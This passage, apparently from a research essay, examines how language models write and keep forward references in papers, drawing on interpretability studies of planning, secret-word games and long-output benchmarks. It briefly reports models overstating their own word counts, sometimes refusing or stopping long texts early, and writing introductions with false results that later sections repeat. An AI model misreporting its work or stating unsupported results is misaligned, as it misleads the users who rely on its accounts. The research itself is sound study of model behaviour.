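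*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) describes another way training can go wrong. In one of its tasks, the model has to name two siblings and then their parent. The natural method is to choose the parent first and then pick two of its children. But when the model learns to predict the parent, both children are already in the context, so it can look up whose children they are and gets no practice in choosing a parent beforehand. It then has to learn pair by pair which children belong together. For 10 parents with 20 children each, this means about 4,000 pairs, compared with 200 links between parent and child.

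The task is artificial, but a similar shortcut exists in papers. After a section headed "4 Setup", the model can predict that the next heading starts with "5" by adding one. It can often guess "Experiments" as well, since experiments usually follow a setup. It can do both without using the reference in the introduction. The model needs the reference only when the sections are in an unusual order, so it learns to use references mostly from papers like that.

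There are also texts whose probabilities no efficient model can estimate well, however much data it has. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) proves this for a version of Yudkowsky's hash example. The proof assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, exist, as cryptographers widely believe. To make each text, a computer takes a seed of $n$ random binary digits and quickly expands it into $2n$ digits with a pseudorandom generator, a program whose output no fast test can distinguish from true randomness. The text gives those $2n$ digits first and the seed last. On long texts of this kind, the loss of every efficient next-token model exceeds the minimum by almost $n$ bits or more.

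If the seed came first, the model could easily write the text by giving each digit of the seed a probability of one half and then computing the remaining digits. A model that starts with the output has almost no chance of writing $2n$ digits that some seed could have produced, since at most one string in $2^n$ can come from a seed. So the order of writing can make a large difference for a model with limited computation, even though the chain rule holds for both orders.

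Section numbers are easier because only a few are plausible, and once the model has written that the experiments are in Section 5, it only has to put three sections between them and the introduction. It is harder to write an introduction that gives the result of a long calculation before the working. GPT-4's failed multiplications are a small example of this problem. Letting the model do the working first, where the reader doesn't see it, helps.

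Finally, the chain rule guarantees a matching paper only if the model writes the body after the reference. Suppose instead that a user has already finished the body and asks for an introduction without showing the body to the model. The model draws "4", "5" or "6" as before, but can no longer adjust the body to match. Its number will be right in 39.5% of such papers, by the same calculation as for the model that ignores its own reference. Always writing "4" would raise this to 50%, and no method that relies on these probabilities alone can do better. If the headings were in its context, the model could copy the correct number from them.

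An introduction has to match the measurements, just as it has to match the hidden body. If the error in the real experiment fell by 12% but the introduction gives the drop as 40%, a results section that also gives 40% is consistent with the introduction but false.

### Learning from source files or from extracted text

What a model learns about references also depends on whether developers train it on a paper's LaTeX source, where one exists, or on text extracted from the finished PDF. The running example looks quite different in the two versions.

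| Part of the paper | LaTeX source | Text extracted from the PDF |
|---|---|---|
| Reference in the introduction | `Section~\ref{sec:experiments} reports the experiments` | Section 5 reports the experiments |
| Heading | `\section{Experiments}` | 5 Experiments |
| Beside the heading | `\label{sec:experiments}` | nothing |
| What has to match | Two copies of a name | A number and the position of a heading |
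| Effect of an extra section in between | None | The number must change |

Text extracted from finished documents is full of literal reference numbers that point to the right place. For instance, the introduction of Mazor and colleagues' paper presents its first result as an informal version of "Theorem 3.2 and Theorem 3.3", long before either theorem appears. By the chain rule, a model that predicts this text has to learn which numbers are likely, and that the theorems in Section 3 must then match them. It also learns that introductions state specific numbers confidently. The extracted text doesn't show that software filled in those numbers after the authors had finished writing.

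A source file usually contains no section numbers, so the model has to learn that experiments sections tend to have labels such as `sec:experiments` or `sec:exp`, and that a name used in `\ref` must appear later in a `\label`. In the example with three possible positions, writing the literal "5" changes the probabilities from 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15 to 0, 1 and 0. Writing `\ref{sec:experiments}` leaves them unchanged, so the model can still split the background section in two.

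Source files can also preserve some of the process that Newman found missing. LaTeX ignores anything on a line after a percent sign, and authors use this space for comments to themselves. Le and colleagues describe a student who wrote a paragraph's main point in a comment before writing the paragraph. Recording such ideas made up 7.0% of the logged actions. If the student leaves the comment in, the source gives a model both the plan and the text that carries it out, while the PDF has only the text.

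A model trained on both PDF text and LaTeX source may learn both ways of writing references, and which one it uses probably depends on the format of the document it's writing. It will tend to write "Section 5" in a chat window, as in a PDF, and `\ref` in a `.tex` file. It can still get the label wrong, for example by using `sec:experiments` in the introduction and `sec:experiment` beside the heading. LaTeX will flag that mistake, but it won't flag a wrong literal number.

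## Does a model already represent the later text when it refers to it?

By the chain rule, a model can write a correct forward reference without a plan, provided that it then writes a body to fit the number. A plan would still help, because a model whose internal activity already held a rough outline when it wrote "Section" could favour the number that suits its material over the number that most papers use. Researchers have mostly looked for such plans in rhyming poems. The second line of a couplet has to end with a word that rhymes with the last word of the first line, so researchers know in advance where the planned word will be and roughly what it can be.

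### Reading a plan and changing it

A language model processes each token through a series of layers, and each layer outputs a long list of numbers for that token, called an activation. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google with 27 billion parameters, has 62 layers, each of which outputs 5,376 numbers per token. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. If the model has computed anything about Section 5 while writing the introduction, the result must be in these activations.

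A probe tests whether the information is there. A researcher has the model write many texts, saves the activation $h$ at a chosen token in each one, and notes what the model wrote later. The simplest kind of probe computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b),$$

where training sets the numbers in $W$ and $b$, and the softmax function turns the results into a probability for each possible later word. The researcher then tries the probe on new texts. If it does much better than a guess from word frequencies, the activation contains information about the later text.

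The model may never use that information, though. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes the even numbers in order, starting from 0. A probe could probably predict its output many tokens ahead, but the task doesn't require planning. Similarly, a probe trained on introductions might learn that papers in a certain field usually have their experiments in Section 5, and get the number right from the topic alone. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) also argues that a probe's score depends partly on the probe, since a powerful one can learn things that the model's activity doesn't represent.

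An intervention tests whether the model uses the information. The researcher changes an activation while the model is writing, then lets the model continue. In patching, the new activation comes from a run of the same model on a different text. In steering, the researcher adds a fixed list of numbers to the activation, usually the average difference between the model's activations on two kinds of text. Researchers can also split an activation into features, each of which ideally responds to one recognisable idea, such as rabbits, and turn a single feature up or down. If the later text changes in the expected way, the original activation was at least partly responsible for what the model would have written.

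Hanna and Ameisen call a representation a plan only if it both causes the later word (forward planning) and makes the model write earlier words that lead up to it (backward planning). In "The capital of Texas is Austin", the activation at "Texas" may already represent Austin and help to produce it, but the model would write "is" anyway. Planning the "5" in "see Section 5" would need backward planning, because the model writes the number before the heading that determines its correct value.

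### Choosing "a" or "an"

In Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test, a model has to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", so the model has to write "an" before the word that requires it. They tested Alibaba's Qwen-3 models in several sizes. Those with 1.7 billion parameters or fewer always wrote "a". The 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, and its features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article. The probability of "an" fell when Hanna and Ameisen turned such features off, and rose when they multiplied the features by five in cases that a model had got wrong. It rose even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which often failed without this intervention.

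Another of their tests begins "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which should continue "is 1". Small models produced sentences like "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction, because they gave the correct number once Hanna and Ameisen had supplied the verb, whether the verb was right or wrong, but the result didn't affect their own choice of verb. When the supplied verb was wrongly "is", the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models instead tended to write "1", even though the subtraction gave a different number.

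A model could fail in the same way on a section number, writing the usual "5" even when it has enough information to work out where the experiments will go.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, planned over a whole line of verse. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku wrote the second line.

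Turning down the "rabbit" features made Haiku end the line with "habit" instead, and it also changed the words in between. Normally the "rabbit" features promoted features that respond to comparisons, which helped to produce the word "like". Lindsey and colleagues also turned down the features for both rhyme words and turned up a "green" feature found in another poem. This made a different final word likely when they did it at the line break, but had no effect at any other token.

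They then added "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", Haiku's own second line was "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

This is good evidence that Haiku sometimes plans both forward and backward. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, either their tools missed the features or Haiku had no plan. They also say that their method of tracing features gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their examples from those. Since Haiku's parameters are private, other researchers have had to look for planning in open models.

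### Do other models plan their rhymes?

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, steered 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each of ten rhymes, such as "-ight", they averaged a model's activations over 85 first lines with that ending. To steer the model from one rhyme to another, they subtracted the first rhyme's average from the second's and added 1.5 times the difference at a single token. Adding it at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme of the second line in every model. Most models reached the new rhyme about as often as they had rhymed correctly without steering. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal and present in models with as few as 1 billion parameters, the smallest they tested.

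In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) reached a much more cautious conclusion from 14 models in the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In all three families, probes could predict the coming rhyme word from the activation at the line break. In the largest model of each family, they predicted it clearly better from that activation than from the one at the first word of the second line.

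Ma and Rui then patched the models' activations. In one pair of texts, the first lines were identical except that one ended in "fright" and the other in "fear". They ran the model on the "fright" version, replaced the activations at one token with those from the "fear" version, and checked whether the second line now rhymed with "fear". The table gives the success rates for five such pairs, with 20 attempts at each.

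| Model | Patched at the last word of line one | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

None of the other models got above 7% at the line break. In Llama-3.1-70B, the line break carries information about the rhyme, but replacing it has almost no effect. In Gemma-3-27B, a few attention heads around layer 30 copy the information from the last word to the line break, where the later layers use it. Ma and Rui traced most of this copying to five heads.

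The two papers' results agree where they overlap, even though the papers sound contradictory. Maar and colleagues also found a strong effect at the line break only in Gemma3 27B and in Gemma2 9B, an older model that Ma and Rui didn't test. Ma and Rui repeated their main experiment with steering instead of patching and found the same overall pattern, so the choice between the two methods doesn't matter much.

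The teams look for a plan in different places, one at the last word of the first line and the other at the line break. Changing the last word's activation from "fright" to "fear" is much like giving the model a different poem, because that word is already written when the second line begins. A model that chose its rhyme at the last moment would also respond to this change. A line break has no sound of its own, so an effect there is better evidence that the model prepared something in advance.

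But Maar and colleagues have other evidence. They deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, and had each model fill in the missing word. All the models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the line must have led up to it. Steering also changed the middle of the line. One model had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing", and when steered towards "-ight" it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". For questions with one-word answers, steering at the end of the question from a noun like "eye" to one like "heart" shifted the article from "an" towards "a" in all 23 models.

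Researchers disagree on this point. Hanna and Ameisen found little backward planning in Qwen-3 couplets. They steered models towards a new rhyme, collected the second lines and removed the last word of each. The steered model then completed both these lines and the ones it had written without steering. It reached the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the steered wording hadn't made that rhyme easier to reach.

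The difference between the tests may explain this. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the first line and the steering were both still in place, and together they strongly favored the new rhyme whatever text came in between. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, which left only the wording of the second line to suggest a rhyme. A weak effect could therefore show up in their test but not in Hanna and Ameisen's. The results for the two largest models in Hanna and Ameisen's test, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, also leaned slightly toward backward planning.

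Small models may choose the rhyme late. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave Haiku's carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". The features for "habit" affected the output only at the very end of the line. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, first reported that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B had a planning site like Haiku's. A July 2026 correction explained that the effective position was the last token before the rhyme word, and that changing the line break has no effect in these models.

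But Gemma-2-2B did plan in some of the programming tasks that Nainani and colleagues gave it. One task was to sort a list of pairs by their second item, which has index 1. A feature for this "1" was active eight tokens before it and helped to produce a comma. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket without writing the comma or the "1", and failed the task. The model had no detectable plan in other tasks, or even at neighbouring tokens.

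### From a line to a whole answer

The body of a paper is much longer than a line of verse. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict six properties of a model's whole answer from its activation at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything. The properties included the answer's length in tokens, the number of steps in a maths solution, and which animal would appear in a story. For models trained to follow instructions, the predicted lengths and step counts correlated strongly with the real ones. The probes also worked, though less accurately, on prompts from other datasets.

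Of these, the number of steps is most like a section number, since both depend on how many numbered parts the model will write. But harder problems need more steps, so a probe could predict the number of steps by picking up the difficulty of the problem in the prompt, even if the model hasn't settled on a number. Dong and colleagues did no interventions and say that the question of cause is still open.

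Hanna and Ameisen ran the missing intervention for the story animals. Their probes worked about as well as the original ones on Llama-3-8B, which both teams tested. For pairs of prompts that led to different animals, they replaced all the activations at the last token of one prompt with those from the other. The story switched to the other prompt's animal in fewer than 10% of cases, and usually the animal didn't change. The rest of the prompt was still in place, so the model could have used that to choose the animal. It also had little need to plan ahead, because almost any animal would fit in a phrase like "a small, curious fox".

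Dong and colleagues also had models estimate the length of their own answers in tokens. Base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions, gave estimates with almost no relation to the real length, and most of the others did only slightly better. The probes were far more accurate than either. This is a bad sign for section numbers, because a model that writes "Section 5" is also describing the structure of its own text. However, the comparison is a little unfair, because Dong and colleagues checked each estimate against an answer that the model had written separately, so a model got no credit for announcing a length and then keeping to it.

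Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, tried to recover the later text itself from a model's activations at the break between two paragraphs. They worked mainly with Llama-3.2-3B. One method puts the activations into a fresh copy of the model with no other context and lets it write. The other trains a simple probe to turn the activations into a summary of the next paragraph, which a separate program expands into text.

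They compared the results with the paragraph the model had actually written. As a baseline, they gave the model the first few tokens of that paragraph, without the rest of the document, and had it continue.

| How the text was produced | Average similarity to the real paragraph |
|---|---|
| No information | 0.20 |
| Activations moved into a fresh copy | 0.43 |
| First five tokens of the real paragraph | 0.50 |
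| Trained probe | 0.55 |
| Second attempt with the whole earlier document | 0.82 |

The probe was better at topics than at details. In 76% of cases it produced a paragraph in a related field or closer, compared with 51% for a model that had seen ten real tokens. But only 3% of its paragraphs shared a moderate amount of detail with the original, compared with 17% for a model that had seen five real tokens.

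Pochinkov and colleagues describe this as a look-ahead of 5 to 10 tokens, which is a measure of information rather than distance. The activations provide about as much information about the next paragraph as its first 5 to 10 tokens would.

Pochinkov and colleagues also tested whole documents, the closest anyone in these studies came to looking for a table of contents. They used a probe to generate an outline of the coming document from the activation at the end of the prompt. The subject was at least moderately right in 54% of cases, but only 24% of the outlines shared even minimal details with the real one. They call these results relatively weak. Even the matching subjects may be weak evidence that the model represents the later text, since each prompt included a title, some topics to cover and an approximate length.

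In another experiment, they used Gemma-2-9B to find out when information about the next paragraph appears. They chose 20 pairs of topics, with a paragraph on each, and decoded text from tokens on either side of the break between the paragraphs. The decoded text's similarity to the second topic averaged 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. If models write long papers in the same way, most of the information about Section 5 appears when they reach that section, long after the introduction has referred to it.

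### How far ahead do models plan?

There is no single answer, partly because the studies measure different things.

| Later text | How far ahead | Source | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact tokens in general text | Fewer than 8 tokens | Ma and Rui | Probe |
| Token in a made-up grammar | Information falls to a fifth by 10 tokens | Ustaomeroglu and colleagues | Statistical link |
| A digit in a program | 8 tokens | Nainani and colleagues | Intervention |
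| Rhyme word in the next line | About 8 tokens | Ma and Rui | Intervention, in Gemma-3-27B |
| Topic of the next paragraph | One paragraph | Pochinkov and colleagues | Decoded text |
| Length of the answer | The whole answer | Dong and colleagues | Probe |

Researchers can detect vague information about a model's later text further ahead than exact information. They can detect the rough length of a whole answer in advance, but exact words only a few tokens ahead, unless something like a rhyme restricts the choice. A section number is a difficult case because it has to be exact and its target may be thousands of tokens away.

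How far ahead a model represents later text also depends on the task. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained small models from scratch and measured how much the activity before an answer had in common with the activity behind each later token. In a grammar exercise, this overlap faded quickly. In a puzzle where the model had to find a path through a network, it stayed strong for several steps, and in the short version it was stronger for the second step than for the first. That would make sense if the model partly worked backwards from the goal.

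The activity also carried information about a correct path that the model didn't take. It carried 7.6 times as much about this path as about a dead end in the short puzzles, and 1.45 times as much in the longer ones. A model about to write a section number could represent several possible outlines in the same way. But these models were trained only on puzzles, and nobody intervened on them.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan only after they have exhausted simpler ways of improving their predictions. For section numbers, the simpler way is to learn what papers in a field usually look like, and this already improves predictions a lot. I therefore expect the pressure to plan section numbers to be fairly weak.

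Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, found that how much a model has already written also matters. They had two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters write lists of 60 guesses at the heights of random British adults, and used regression to predict later guesses from earlier activations. The predictions were much worse for guesses further ahead, but at a fixed distance of eight tokens (less than three guesses) they improved as the list grew. By the end of the list, they explained nearly 80% of the variation for the Llama model and almost all of it for Qwen.

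Their explanation is that a prompt written by a person leaves the model's continuation uncertain, while the model's own output is more familiar and narrows the possibilities. In a second experiment, the models continued a list of random numbers. When the true average was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9, but it averaged 9.4 when the list consisted of numbers Llama had written. Qwen's first numbers were much closer to the true average in both cases.

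If papers behave like these lists, the introduction is the worst place to ask a model for a later section's number, because the target is far away and the model has written very little. But papers may well not behave like them. Regression shows only that the later numbers were predictable, and a list can become predictable by becoming repetitive, like the 0, 2, 4, 6 example.

Dong and colleagues found a different pattern for the story animals. Their probes did well at the start of the answer, worse in the middle and better again near the end. The two results are compatible because Dong and colleagues tracked a single word as the model got closer to it, whereas Yan and colleagues always looked eight tokens ahead.

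### What this means for "Section 5 reports the experiments"

None of these experiments involves a reference to a section, figure or table. They are only indirectly relevant to the example sentence, and more relevant to some parts of it than others.

Activations at the end of a prompt carry some information about the general content of the answer. This evidence applies most directly to the word "experiments", because a model may well represent the fact that its paper will include them. However, the model could probably use the word without representing that fact, since most papers of this kind include experiments.

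There is much weaker evidence that the model plans the "5". To do so, it would have to represent how many sections come before the experiments. The outlines that Pochinkov and colleagues decoded were too vague to give this count. The probes for solution steps gave only a rough count, and a section number has to be exact. The information would also have to affect the number that the model writes. Interventions have shown a later word influencing an earlier one across a phrase or a line, but not across several sections.

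Whether anybody ran the experiments is a question that no study of activations can settle.

These results may underestimate how much current models plan. Haiku dates from 2024, the open models have at most 72 billion parameters, and planning generally increased with size within a family. But a model that has written an outline first doesn't need a hidden plan for the number.

The same tools could test this directly. A researcher could collect prompts that lead a model to put a paper's experiments in Section 4 or Section 5 without mentioning either number. In a paper where the experiments come fifth, the researcher would stop the model just after it writes "Section" in the introduction and patch in the activations from a paper where they come fourth. If the model then wrote "4" instead of "5", the activations would have affected the number.

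That alone wouldn't prove that the activations represented the rest of the paper. They might only have favoured one digit over another, and the later headings might then have followed whichever number was on the page. To test this, the researcher could keep the patch but force the model to write "5" anyway. If the experiments still ended up in Section 4, the activations must have carried some information about the order of the sections.

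## How does a model keep to a reference once it has written it?

After a model writes "Section 5 reports the experiments", the sentence stays in its context and can influence every later token. The reference will be correct if the model uses that sentence when it writes the later headings and reaches a fifth section.

A model uses earlier text through attention. For each new token, an attention head computes a list of numbers, $q$, and compares it with a list $k_j$ that it has computed for each token $j$ in the context. The better the match, the more information the head copies from that token. Token $j$ receives this share of the head's attention:

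$$a_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_i \exp(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the length of each list. When the model is about to write a heading, a head may match strongly with "Section 5" and "experiments" in the introduction. Later layers can use what it copies to make "Experiments" less likely as heading 4 and more likely as heading 5.

The shares add up to 1, so each token added to the context leaves less for the others. Suppose the exponent for the "5" is 8 higher than for every other token. In a context of 1,000 tokens, the "5" gets 75% of the attention, but in a context of 20,000 tokens it gets only 13%. If training has made the head match more sharply, so that the lead is 12, the "5" gets 89% in the longer context. A real model has many heads, and real text is less uniform, but the arithmetic shows why a reference can be harder to retrieve in a long document,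 and why length alone doesn't make it impossible.

### From the introduction to the fifth heading

If the introduction says that the experiments are in Section 5, the model has to write three sections between the introduction and the experiments. Almost any heading will do for Section 2, but the reference matters most when the model chooses the heading for Section 4. After Background and Method, the usual next heading is "Experiments", and only the sentence in the introduction favours something else, such as "Setup". If the model fails to retrieve that sentence, the experiments become Section 4 and the reference is wrong.

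A model that does retrieve the sentence must also identify the number of the heading it is writing. This is easy in a document that shows its section numbers. LaTeX source usually doesn't show them, so a model that has typed a literal "Section 5" must count the `\section` commands since then, skipping unnumbered ones.

The material can also need more sections than the model planned. If the method takes two sections, one for the theory and one for the algorithm, the setup becomes Section 5 and the experiments move to Section 6. The model can still keep its earlier reference to Section 5 correct by making the setup a subsection of the experiments, but it has to do this before it writes the heading "5 Setup".

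The model may also end the paper too early. A model ends a text by writing a special token, which it samples the same way as any other token, so it can stop wherever an ending is plausible.

Finally, the introduction may no longer be in the context. When a long job exceeds the limit, the software that runs the model may drop the oldest text or replace it with a summary. A summary like "the introduction presents the problem and outlines the paper" doesn't contain the "5". The model then does no better than one that ignores its own reference, which was right 39.5% of the time in the earlier example.

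### Choices that the model hasn't written down

The sentence "Section 5 reports the experiments" specifies what the model has to write later and where. The forward reference "A later section will show why" doesn't include the reason, and the model may or may not already have one when it writes that sentence.

Guessing games can test this. In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes/no questions. According to *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), a chatbot that agrees to think of an object leaves open every object that fits its answers so far, whereas a person would choose one and stick to it. Each new answer rules some objects out. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026), which proposes the game as a lesson for students, compares this to a version described by the physicist John Archibald Wheeler, in which the questions gradually create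 the object.

A random choice carries over to later text only if some token records it. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, explains why with a simple case. A user asks a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". The model's internal state depends only on the tokens so far, so every run that reaches "DONE" through the same tokens is in the same state. If the user then asks for the number and the runs give different answers, the difference must have arisen while the model was writing the answer.

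Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 models on a similar game. They told each model to think of a number from 1 to 10, and then asked "Is the number you're thinking of 1?", and so on up to 10, each time in a fresh conversation. For a player with a secret number who answers honestly,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes to } i) = 1.$$

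For 11 of the 17 models, the sum was below 0.05, so they answered no to almost every number. One version of GPT-4o scored 1.085, close to the correct value of 1, but this seems to have been a coincidence, because its sum was 2.18 with three numbers to choose from and 0.08 with twenty. Even a sum of exactly 1 wouldn't prove that a model had a secret number, because a model that answered yes at random one time in ten would also score 1.

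In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tracked each model's secret choice through a whole game. They gave the model ten candidates, and after every turn they copied the conversation and asked in the copy which one it had chosen. GPT-4o named a different candidate from the turn before in 43% of turns when the candidates were numbers, and in 23% when they were things of various kinds. It changed its answer at least once in every game, as did most of the other models. Luo and colleagues describe this as a drifting belief. Shkolnikov objects that asking the question changes the model's state, so the answers don't show that the model had any belief beforehand. Under either interpretation, a writer can't rely on the secret choice in later text.

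### What hangman implies for "a later section will show why"

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, offer a proof that a chatbot can't keep a secret word fixed if its replies depend only on the visible conversation. Suppose two words still fit the letters so far, and the user guesses a letter that is in only one of them. The correct reply depends on which word is the secret. But the conversation is the same in both cases, so the model gives the same reply, or draws its reply from the same probabilities.

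The proof assumes that the secret could have been either word. It doesn't apply to a model that always chose "planet", since that model could work out the same word again on every turn. A model can also work out a reason again if the text already implies it. If the introduction has said that the method runs out of memory on long inputs, a model that says it will explain the failures on long inputs later will probably give that explanation. If several explanations would fit, the model may not choose between them until it writes the section.

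Baldelli and colleagues had four open models host 50 games of hangman each. After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation. In one copy, they asked for the secret word, and in the others they asked whether it was one of five candidates that fit the visible letters. The model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and no other. The models passed in only 2% to 12% of games. Software that stored and retrieved parts of the visible conversation didn't help, because the word had never appeared there. When the models kept private notes, which they rewrote every turn, they passed in 76% to 100% of games. One note contained the line "Secret word: planet".

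The notes helped less when the model played a patient with a secret illness. Three of the four models improved a lot, but Qwen3 32B went only from 12% to 18%. Without notes, it often gave the illness away, which counted as a failure.

Hidden reasoning can't help a model keep to a reference if the software discards it. When Baldelli and colleagues tried hangman on Google's Gemini 3 in November 2025, the summary of its reasoning showed that it had chosen "GALAXY". On the next turn, it told the user that the word had no "A", and the summary now gave the word as "JUNGLE". Chat services at the time discarded the reasoning after each turn. So if a user asked for an introduction in one message and the rest of the paper in the next, and the introduction said "a later section will show why", the model would lose any explanation it had worked out unless the introduction also included it.

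A late choice can still be a good one. Under the rules in *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025), a model loses at twenty questions only if its answers contradict each other, so a model with no fixed word can win. A paper is likewise consistent if the eventual reason fits everything before it. Contradictions are more likely when separate runs write different sections from the same introduction, since each may settle on its own reason. A model may also have made a choice before writing it down. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) reports that a model's answer often settles internally before it appears in the text.

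Writing the choice down doesn't guarantee that the model will keep to it, either. In another of Huang and colleagues' games, a model secretly chose an object and answered up to 250 questions, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o avoided contradicting itself in 13.5% of games. This rose to 21% when the questioner reminded it of the object at every step, and to 27.5% when the model also had the correct rankings of the objects by weight, size and so on. A paper has far fewer than 250 references, but one mistake can send a reader to the wrong section.

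### Required content in required places

Tests of long outputs are closer to the running example. In most of them, the user sets the requirement instead of the model, but as in the example, text near the beginning specifies what must appear at a numbered place later.

Wu, Hee and colleagues (2025), in *LongGenbench*, asked models to write, for example, a description of a 100-floor skyscraper, floor by floor. Each prompt contained several requirements, such as a gym on floor 34, shops on floors 1 to 9, and a small garden on every tenth floor from floor 20. Other prompts asked for a year of diary entries or menus, or a plan of a city block by block. There were 800 prompts at each of two lengths, about 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. (An unrelated benchmark, also called *LongGenBench* (2024), has models answer many short questions in one long response and doesn't test position.)

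The table gives results for five of the 13 models. "Parts written" is the share of floors, days or blocks that the model described at all.

| Model | Parts written, 16K | Requirements met, 16K | Parts written, 32K | Requirements met, 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 97.0% | 33.4% | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen2-72B | 94.3% | 27.1% | 66.2% | 21.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.5% | 22.0% | 77.6% | 20.6% |
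| Llama-3.1-70B | 79.3% | 29.2% | 63.1% | 26.3% |
| GPT-4o | 67.2% | 24.4% | not tested | not tested |

GPT-4o mini wrote nearly every floor but met only a third of the requirements, so stopping early can't explain most of its failures. It reached floor 34 but put something other than what was required there. Models did worse as the text grew, with a clear decline after about 4,000 tokens, and did worst on repeated requirements, like the gardens.

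These rates are probably much worse than those for section numbers. A gym could be on any floor, so the model can get its location only from the prompt, whereas the sections of a paper have a usual order. A paper also has perhaps six sections instead of 100.

*LongWeave* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) includes a task in which the model can't rely on a usual order. It has to write a long dictionary of random-looking entries and put one given entry at an exact position, much as an author might need a particular figure to be the third. Two small models, LongWriter-glm4-9B and Phi-4-mini, scored below 5 out of 100 on this task. The score also depends on length and on whether the entry appears at all, so it doesn't measure counting errors alone. Across the benchmark's seven tasks, the best of 23 models, DeepSeek-R1, scored 54.56%.

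### Stopping early and skipping sections

A forward reference fails if the model never writes the section it points to. In *LIFEBENCH*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 26 models for texts of 16 to 8,192 words. Most models came reasonably close to the requested length on short texts, but at 4,096 words and above, none consistently scored more than 40 out of 100 when asked for an exact length. The scoring is strict. A text that is too short by a fraction $x$ of the requested length scores $100e^{-5x}$, so one that is 18% short scores about 40.

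A paper's word count doesn't affect its section numbers, since a paper with five short sections still has a Section 5. The more important failure here is that some models ended the text early or refused to write it, which happened in more than 10% of cases on average at 8,192 words.

Zhang and colleagues also had the models state at the end how many words they had written. On long texts, the models tended to write less than requested and overstate their word counts. GLM-4-9B-Chat just repeated the number the user had asked for. A model could make the same mistake in a paper by announcing six sections, writing five, and referring in the conclusion to "the six sections of this paper".

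He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, counted sections directly. They asked models for between 5 and 500 chapters or other numbered parts, and ran each task five times to see how much the results varied. The models failed about half the time when asked for up to 50 sections, and none completed the task when asked for more. The table shows the results for 100 sections.

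| Model | Average number of sections written | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.0 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.3 | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.7 | 1.7 |
| Falcon3-Mamba-7B | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| LongWriter-8B | 45.0 | 21.4 |

Some models stopped early, often with a remark such as "I hope these sections are helpful". Others wrote the first few sections and then skipped to the last one. Skipping can break references in a document that still appears to have an ending. If the headings run from "Chapter 7" straight to "Chapter 40", a reference to Chapter 20 points to nothing, even though the final chapter has the expected number.

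He and colleagues measured how much attention two small Qwen2.5 models paid to the requirements in the prompt while writing a diary with 40 sections. At first, attention rose each time the model began a new section, which is when it needs the requirements most. The 3-billion-parameter model followed the instructions for about 1,500 tokens. Its attention to the requirements then dropped almost to zero, and it began to repeat itself. The 7-billion-parameter model skipped to the final section just after an unusually large rise in attention at around token 750. He and colleagues point out that these are correlations, so the change in attention may be a symptom of the failure rather than its cause. They also suggest that early stopping happens because the prompt no longer fits in the context, but that seems unlikely for outputs of a few hundred words.

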